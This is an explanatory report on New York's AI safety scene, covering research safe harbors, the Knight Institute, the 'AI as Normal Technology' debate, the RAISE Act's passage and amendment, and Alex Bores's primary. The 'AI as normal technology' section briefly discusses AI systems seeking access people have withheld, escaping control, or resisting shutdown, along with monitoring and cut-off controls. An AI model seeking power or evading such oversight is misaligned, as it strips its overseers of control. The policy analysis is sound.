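One objection is that criminals would pose as researchers. Longpre and colleagues reply that protection would depend on conduct, so anyone who broke the law or ignored the disclosure rules would lose it when a court or reviewer examined the case. This is a good answer for the legal promise, because courts routinely judge conduct after the event. It is weaker for accounts, since a company has to decide whether to block a suspicious user before it knows what the user will do. They accept that telling researchers from criminals is the hard part, which is why they want independent reviewers.

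The campaign had some early success. OpenAI responded to a draft by extending its protections to "academic model safety research", though the scope remained unclear. Researchers also petitioned the US Copyright Office for an exemption, and the Justice Department and members of Congress sent letters of support. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* noted that the next chance to change those rules was three years away. In May 2026, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who had helped write the proposal, said in the Knight Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* that the federal government had still taken no concrete action on safe harbors.

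### AI and democratic freedoms

The Knight Institute's other work on AI is mostly about speech, transparency and democratic government. The institute has urged a federal appeals court to reject the AI company xAI's attempt to block a California law on disclosing training data, and has taken a position on whether federal law should override state AI laws.

The Knight Institute held a symposium called *Artificial Intelligence and Democratic Freedoms* at Columbia on 10 and 11 April 2025 with its senior AI adviser, the philosopher Seth Lazar. Columbia Engineering co-sponsored it. The programme included panels on regulation, AI agents, public debate and how society could prepare for much more powerful systems.

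Two panels dealt directly with AI safety. One started from the view that narrowly technical research mischaracterises the risks of AI and misses ways to reduce them, because harm also depends on the people and institutions that use a system. The other asked how safety measures affect free expression. Training a model to refuse requests may protect its developer from lawsuits and embarrassment, but limits what users can write with it. Alignment researchers more often worry that a model will refuse too little.

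The institute's list of AI publications includes similar work, such as a scheme for classifying AI agents by how independently they operate and a proposal to evaluate harms that develop over repeated conversations.

### AI as a normal technology

In 2025 the Knight Institute also published *AI as Normal Technology*, a widely read argument by the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor against treating AI as a coming superintelligence. Narayanan had been a visiting scientist at the institute. They also call electricity and the internet "normal" technologies, so the word does not mean unimportant. They expect AI to change society over decades, and they think people can remain in control of it without drastic policies or a technical breakthrough.

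They expect slow change because a better model has little economic effect until companies build products with it and people reorganise their work. For nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station, electricity barely affected productivity statistics. Factories had to change their layout before they gained much from it. Similarly, 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Those figures are now old, but the difference between trying a tool and relying on it still matters.

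Narayanan and Kapoor base their argument about superintelligence on a distinction between intelligence and power, which they define as the ability to change one's environment. People today are far more powerful than their distant ancestors because they have better knowledge and tools, not better brains. AI is another such tool, so they argue that it should be compared with people who also have AI. They expect machines to greatly outperform such people in only a few tasks, such as chess, where speed is decisive.

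Narayanan and Kapoor break the feared loss of control into two steps: AI systems gain power as they become more capable, and people then lose control of them. Many alignment researchers doubt that anyone can prevent the first step, so they try to make powerful systems safe. Narayanan and Kapoor would focus on limiting the systems' power by giving each one only the access it needs, monitoring its behaviour and installing automatic cut-offs. Bowman's argument for founding ARG suggests this could be difficult, because a system with almost any long-term goal has a reason to seek access that people have withheld.

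The two sides also disagree about the main source of danger. Narayanan and Kapoor think most of it comes from the use of AI, so slow adoption gives society time to adjust. But slow adoption would not protect against a system that caused serious damage while its developer was still testing it.

The essay makes testable predictions, including that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams of them, at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. AI forecasters have improved quickly since 2025, and the first prediction looks less safe than it did then.

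The journalist Derek Thompson accepts the economic argument but not the reassurance about risk. He thinks AI's unpredictable new abilities may justify extraordinary measures, such as stopping a company from selling a dangerous product. In their May 2026 reply, Kapoor and Narayanan agree that attackers do not have to wait for businesses to adopt AI. They therefore propose countering misuse through *resilience*, meaning better defences across society, such as security testing for hospitals and power grids and closer screening of synthetic biology orders. They argue that restricting the best models would help for only a few months, until freely downloadable ones caught up. They also concede that the federal government has been bad at the patient, coordinated work that resilience requires, which makes their alternative harder to rely on.

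### The Columbia AI Alignment Club

The Columbia AI Alignment Club (CAIAC), a student group with a more direct interest in catastrophic risk, supports undergraduates and graduate students who research ways to reduce the dangers of advanced AI. Students can also apply for its technical and policy fellowships. Its semester-long introductory reading group has one track on machine learning and another on policy, so students do not need to be programmers to take part. CAIAC also runs the weekly paper club that met at Collider.

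### Cornell Tech

Cornell Tech is Cornell University's graduate campus on Roosevelt Island in New York City. The university's main campus, more than 150 miles away in Ithaca, has a separate student club that has canvassed on AI policy. Research in Ithaca is part of the state's AI safety work but not the city's.

Cornell Tech's clearest recent project in this area is a collaboration with Mastercard on methods for evaluating and auditing generative AI. According to the Cornell Chronicle's *Cornell Tech Partners With Mastercard to Advance AI Governance Standards*, the researchers will study how to make such systems more transparent and more beneficial in practice. Mastercard's AI governance programme supports the work. The core faculty specialise in algorithmic fairness, AI evaluation, technology ethics and how people interact with AI.

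As at the Knight Institute, the emphasis is on fairness, auditing and accountability more than on loss of control. The subjects overlap, because auditing is one of the controls that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend for advanced AI. But an audit that finds a system treating customers unfairly would not necessarily reveal whether it would resist being shut down. The announcement describes a research plan and has no results yet. Mastercard's support raises a milder version of the independence problem that Longpre and colleagues identified, because a payments company has less at stake in a favourable verdict on a frontier model than the model's developer does.

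## The community's part in the RAISE Act debate

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act places legal duties on the developers of frontier models, whereas the safe harbor proposal and Cornell Tech's auditing research depend on companies' cooperation. The legislature passed the bill in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after legislators agreed to weaken it, and the amended version takes effect on 1 January 2027. Several people in or near the city's AI safety community campaigned for the bill, but only its State Assembly sponsor, Alex Bores, clearly affected the outcome.

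### What the legislature passed

The text that passed, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), covered companies that had trained at least one frontier model and spent more than $100 million in total on computing to train such models. A frontier model was one trained with more than 10²⁶ computational operations, at a computing cost of over $100 million. The definition also included models made by *distillation*, in which a developer uses a large model to train a smaller one with similar abilities, if the smaller model's computing cost exceeded $5 million.

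Before deploying a frontier model, a company had to write a safety and security protocol, publish it with limited redactions, and put appropriate safeguards in place. It also had to record its safety tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them. The company had 72 hours to report a safety incident to the attorney general and the state's homeland security division.

The strongest provision was a ban on deploying any frontier model that would create "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". Critical harm meant the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in damage. The harm had to come from either a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or a model that, without meaningful human intervention, did something that would be a crime if a person did it. The attorney general could seek up to $10 million for a first violation of the act and $30 million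 for a later one.

### What local supporters did

Bores represents part of Manhattan. BlueDot Impact and its partners billed him as the bill's author when they announced his talk on the RAISE Act and the future of AI policy at the Brooklyn meetup on 30 July 2025. The bill had passed about seven weeks earlier, so the audience could only influence Hochul's decision. It is unknown whether any attendees later contacted her.

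In December, someone tried to influence Hochul more directly by publishing a long appeal on an online forum, asking New Yorkers to call her. The author had spent about 20 hours on it and had left a message on the governor's phone line on 9 December, the day she received the bill. The suggested script had callers say they lived in New York State, so the author probably lived in the state, but not necessarily in the city.

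The appeal asked callers to defend the parts of the bill that went further than SB 53, a similar California law signed that autumn. California's law penalised companies only for breaking their own safety frameworks, whereas New York's bill banned unreasonably risky deployments outright. New York's bill applied to companies based on their spending on computing rather than their revenue, so it could also cover a company such as Safe Superintelligence, which did not plan to earn money soon but might train a frontier model. Companies would have 72 hours to report incidents under New York's bill, compared with 15 days in most cases under California's law, and the maximum fine would be $30 million instead of $1 million.

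The author acknowledged that the bill was weaker than California's law in one respect, since it defined a catastrophe as 100 casualties rather than 50, and that New York's legislators had already removed a requirement for outside audits from an earlier draft. The author was also unsure whether a few phone calls would matter, but thought they were worth making because they took so little effort. In a footnote, the author credited *RTFB*, a close reading of the bill by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, for pointing out the ban on risky deployments, which the author had missed through many drafts.

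The Cornell AI Alignment Club, a student group in Ithaca, says it helped canvass support for the bill, but does not say when, where or how many people its members spoke to.

Some of the bill's supporters in the city had little to do with AI safety research. The December appeal listed Dance/NYC, an organisation for the city's dancers that had urged people to contact Hochul, and S.T.O.P., an anti-surveillance group that had held events.

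Faculty members seem to have said much less about the bill. No letter or testimony for or against it by professors at NYU, Columbia or Cornell Tech has been found, though some may exist. The Knight Institute's work on federal and state AI law is related but does not endorse the bill.

Two of the universities, Cornell and NYU, which is home to the Alignment Research Group, belong to the AI Alliance, a group of technology companies and academic institutions that campaigned against the bill. In *New York's landmark AI safety bill was defanged* (2025), Hayden Field reported that the alliance had spent between $17,000 and $25,000 from 23 November on advertisements warning that the bill would "stifle job growth". The advertisements may have reached more than two million people. Field asked the universities whether they knew of the campaign, and none commented. Membership is poor evidence of what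 a university's researchers thought of the bill, or even of whether its administrators knew about the campaign. The bill exempted universities' academic research, so it posed little direct threat to their work.

### The opponents' arguments

The AI Alliance (2025) wrote to legislative leaders on 10 June, two days before the bill passed. Its main concern was open-source AI, which includes models that anyone can download and modify. Because developers cannot control what others do with a downloaded model, the alliance argued that a duty to anticipate misuse would effectively ban large open-source releases in New York. It also argued that local startups would have to pay for models they could otherwise get free, or settle for worse ones. The bill also drew local opposition from investors in New York startups, who raised similar concerns in a letter carried by Empire Report's *New York Investors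 Raise Concerns with AI Legislation*.

The argument about open-source releases has some force. A company that runs a model on its own computers can add a filter or withdraw the model, but it cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded. That is also a reason to be more careful before releasing a dangerous model. The bill also limited a developer's responsibility for harm caused by someone else to cases where the developer's activities were a substantial factor, the person's conduct was reasonably foreseeable, and better design or security could reasonably have prevented the harm. The alliance called such concepts untested, which was true for AI, but courts have long applied similar ideas in negligence cases.

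NetChoice, a trade association that campaigns for free enterprise online, asked Hochul for a veto a week later. In its *Veto request for New York Senate Bill S6953B* (2025), Patrick Hedger, its policy director, argued that the bill would punish developers for the acts of criminals, and that nobody holds a carmaker liable when a driver speeds. Andrew Gounardes, the Senate sponsor, had also used a car comparison, asking in *Sen. Gounardes' AI Safety Bill Passes the State Senate* (2025) whether parents would let a child ride without a seatbelt or airbags. His comparison fits the bill better, because the bill penalized developers for failing to take precautions, much as carmakers must install seatbelts, and did not give victims a new right to sue.

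Hedger had a stronger argument when he complained that terms such as "unreasonable risk" and "reasonable protections" were vague. A company could not be sure in advance what a court would accept, and supporters could not offer a precise standard. The alternative was to let each company set its own standard, which is roughly what California had done.

The AI Alliance also objected to measuring risk by the amount of computing used in training. Developers keep finding ways to build capable models with less computing, so a fixed threshold will miss more and more of them. The distillation clause partly addressed this by covering some cheaper models derived from large ones, but not efficient models that a company had trained independently.

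Two of Hedger's other objections applied to almost any state law of this kind. The first was that companies would face conflicting state rules when AI needed a national policy. The sponsors had already responded to this argument in a statement published by the New York State Senate, when Congress was considering a ten-year ban on state AI regulation. They said that no industry should go without oversight for so long. Hedger's second objection was that making a company describe how it would reduce harm compels it to speak, which may violate the First Amendment. He cited a 2024 federal appeals court decision on a California law about website design. Removing the ban on risky deployments did not address this objection, because the amended act relies even more on published documents.

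The dispute over state and federal power became more urgent on 11 December 2025, when President Trump signed an executive order directing federal agencies to challenge state AI laws they considered too burdensome, as Mondaq reported. Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days later. The order did not itself cancel the act, but the law firm Skadden warned in its briefing *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026) that the Justice Department might challenge it.

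### How the bill changed

A New York governor can agree to sign a bill on condition that legislators later change its terms through *chapter amendments*. In the second week of December, according to Field's *Parents call for New York governor to sign landmark AI safety bill* (2025), Hochul reportedly proposed rewriting almost the entire bill to make it more favourable to technology companies. On 12 December, more than 150 parents sent her a letter asking her to sign it as passed. Some had lost children to what they described as the harms of chatbots and social media. Two advocacy groups, the Tech Oversight Project (2025) and ParentsTogether, organised the letter.

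Hochul signed the RAISE Act on 19 December. DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes a memorandum in which she objected that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". She signed the legislature's original text along with an agreement to change it, as the National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026) explained, though some news reports gave the impression that she had signed a rewritten bill. Gounardes introduced the changes on 8 January 2026, in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), and Hochul signed them on 27 March.

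| What the forum post wanted kept | Bill passed in June 2025 | Law from 1 January 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on deploying models that pose an unreasonable risk | Included | Removed; large developers must publish and follow their own safety frameworks |
| Coverage by computing cost | More than $100 million spent on training frontier models | Main duties apply to frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million |
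| Incident reports within 72 hours | Included | Kept, but for a narrower set of incidents |
| Penalties of up to $30 million | $10 million for a first violation, $30 million for later ones | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |

The final law kept only the 72-hour deadline, and applies it more narrowly. Under the June bill, a company would have had to report the theft of a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, if the theft clearly increased the risk of critical harm. Under the final law, such a theft counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death, injury or a catastrophe. A company whose most dangerous model was stolen could therefore have no duty under this provision to tell the state until the theft led to harm.

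The act's fines of $1 million and $3 million apply only to developers above the revenue threshold, which leaves a gap. If a company such as Safe Superintelligence trained a frontier model while earning little, it would still have to report incidents within 72 hours and publish basic information when it released the model, but it would not face these fines. The act no longer includes the distillation clause, but it keeps the threshold of 10²⁶ operations that the AI Alliance criticized.

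The final law is stricter in a few places. It lowers the casualty threshold from at least 100 people to more than 50, and it gives developers only 24 hours to alert the relevant authorities if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Every three months, large developers must normally send the state a summary of any assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. A new office in the Department of Financial Services, funded by fees on those developers, will collect the reports and can write further rules. In *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law*, published by the New York State Senate, the sponsors presented this office and the 72-hour deadline as improvements on California's law. Both are improvements, but the office will mostly supervise paperwork, whereas the June bill would have let the attorney general sue over a dangerous release itself.

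### Who influenced the result

The survival of the 72-hour deadline does not show the forum post worked. The parents had asked Hochul to keep the entire bill, and the sponsors had their own reasons to want a law stronger than California's. Nobody has published a count of the calls the post prompted, or any evidence that the governor's staff noticed them. The post also came late. Hochul's proposed rewrite was in the news within days, which suggests her office had been working on it for some time.

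Bores had far more opportunity to affect the outcome. He and Gounardes took the bill through the legislature and pressed for it during the negotiations with Hochul. He also had a kind of access to Hochul that few people at a Brooklyn meetup had. According to the forum post, which cited *The New York Times*, he hosted an AI-themed fundraiser for her in October that brought in $250,000. It is impossible to tell whether the fundraiser helped the bill.

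The opponents had money as well as access. Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch* reported that one industry campaign group put at least $300,000 into fighting AI regulation in the state in 2025. The opponents got much of what they wanted, though not the veto NetChoice had requested. Tech:NYC (2025), which represents the city's technology industry, welcomed the alignment with California as a step away from patchwork regulation. Their success does not prove that lobbying caused the changes either, since California's law gave Hochul a ready model and she had her own reasons to avoid conflicting rules.

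### The primary in New York's 12th district

Bores then ran for Congress in Manhattan, for the seat of the retiring Democrat Jerry Nadler, and the argument over the bill continued during his campaign. Leading the Future, a super PAC (a group that can spend unlimited sums on elections independently of candidates), made him its main target. Its backers include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, and Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the data company Palantir. According to *Consider supporting Alex Bores*, an appeal on the Effective Altruism Forum, the super PAC's advertisements avoided AI safety and attacked Bores for having worked at Palantir.

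Bores lost the Democratic primary on 23 June 2026 to Micah Lasher, another state assemblymember, who won 39% of the vote. The margin was a few thousand votes, according to Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, a group that supports AI regulation. In *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (Axios, 2026), Calvin said Bores had been polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved, and attributed his rise to the backlash. The backlash may partly explain his rise, but groups supporting Bores also spent heavily.

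Published totals for this spending differ because they cover different dates and groups. In early June, Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* showed $5.5 million for Bores and $4.17 million against him. After the vote, Rogelberg's *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (2026) reported $19 million for him and $8 million against. The Washington Examiner's *Micah Lasher wins Democratic primary to succeed Jerry Nadler* also reported $8 million against him, but put spending by all AI groups at about $20 million.

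Before the vote, Particle News' *Big AI money turns Manhattan Democratic primary into industry proxy fight* (2026) counted nearly $30 million from about six super PACs. This may have included the $10 million that a super PAC backed by former mayor Michael Bloomberg spent on Lasher, which NOTUS's *Jerry Nadler's Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary* reported separately. If so, about $20 million came from AI groups, which matches the *Examiner*'s figure. Rogelberg's $27 million is probably the best estimate of the AI groups' final total, which does not include Bloomberg's $10 million.

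Anthropic backs Public First Action, one of several groups on Bores's side, and Brockman's support for Leading the Future is not OpenAI spending, so describing the contest as Anthropic against OpenAI oversimplifies it. According to Transformer's tracker, OpenAI employees made 21 donations to Bores, totaling $57,500, and Anthropic employees made 56, totaling $186,000. The tracker sorts donors by employer, not city, so it doesn't show how much of this money, if any, came from New Yorkers.

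The super PAC money was part of a national campaign. The $19 million spent on Bores was about two-thirds of the nearly $28 million that pro-safety super PACs had spent on all 2026 elections by then. Adam Kovacevich, of the technology trade group Chamber of Progress, told Rogelberg that both sides were partly trying to send a signal to other politicians. His organisation had signed a joint letter against the RAISE Act, published in the R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges New York Lawmakers to Avoid Heavy-Handed AI Mandates*, but his explanation fits the amount of outside money spent on a single Manhattan primary.

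Lasher had also backed the RAISE Act, so his victory was not a vote against it. LegiPlex's *Micah Lasher Authored & Sponsored Legislation* lists him as a co-sponsor of the Assembly bill. That was a much smaller commitment than Bores's, since more than 30 members co-sponsored it, but Lasher also supports a moratorium on building data centres. During the campaign he told Dollars & Sense, in *The AI Safety War in My Back Yard*, that he was the candidate who had "consistently stood up to big tech for over a decade". On election night he promised not to take his cues from either of the big AI companies. Leading the Future had come to support the weakened RAISE Act, according to an article posted by Rep. Lieu's office, though it had spent about $8 million against Bores largely because he had pushed for the stronger version.
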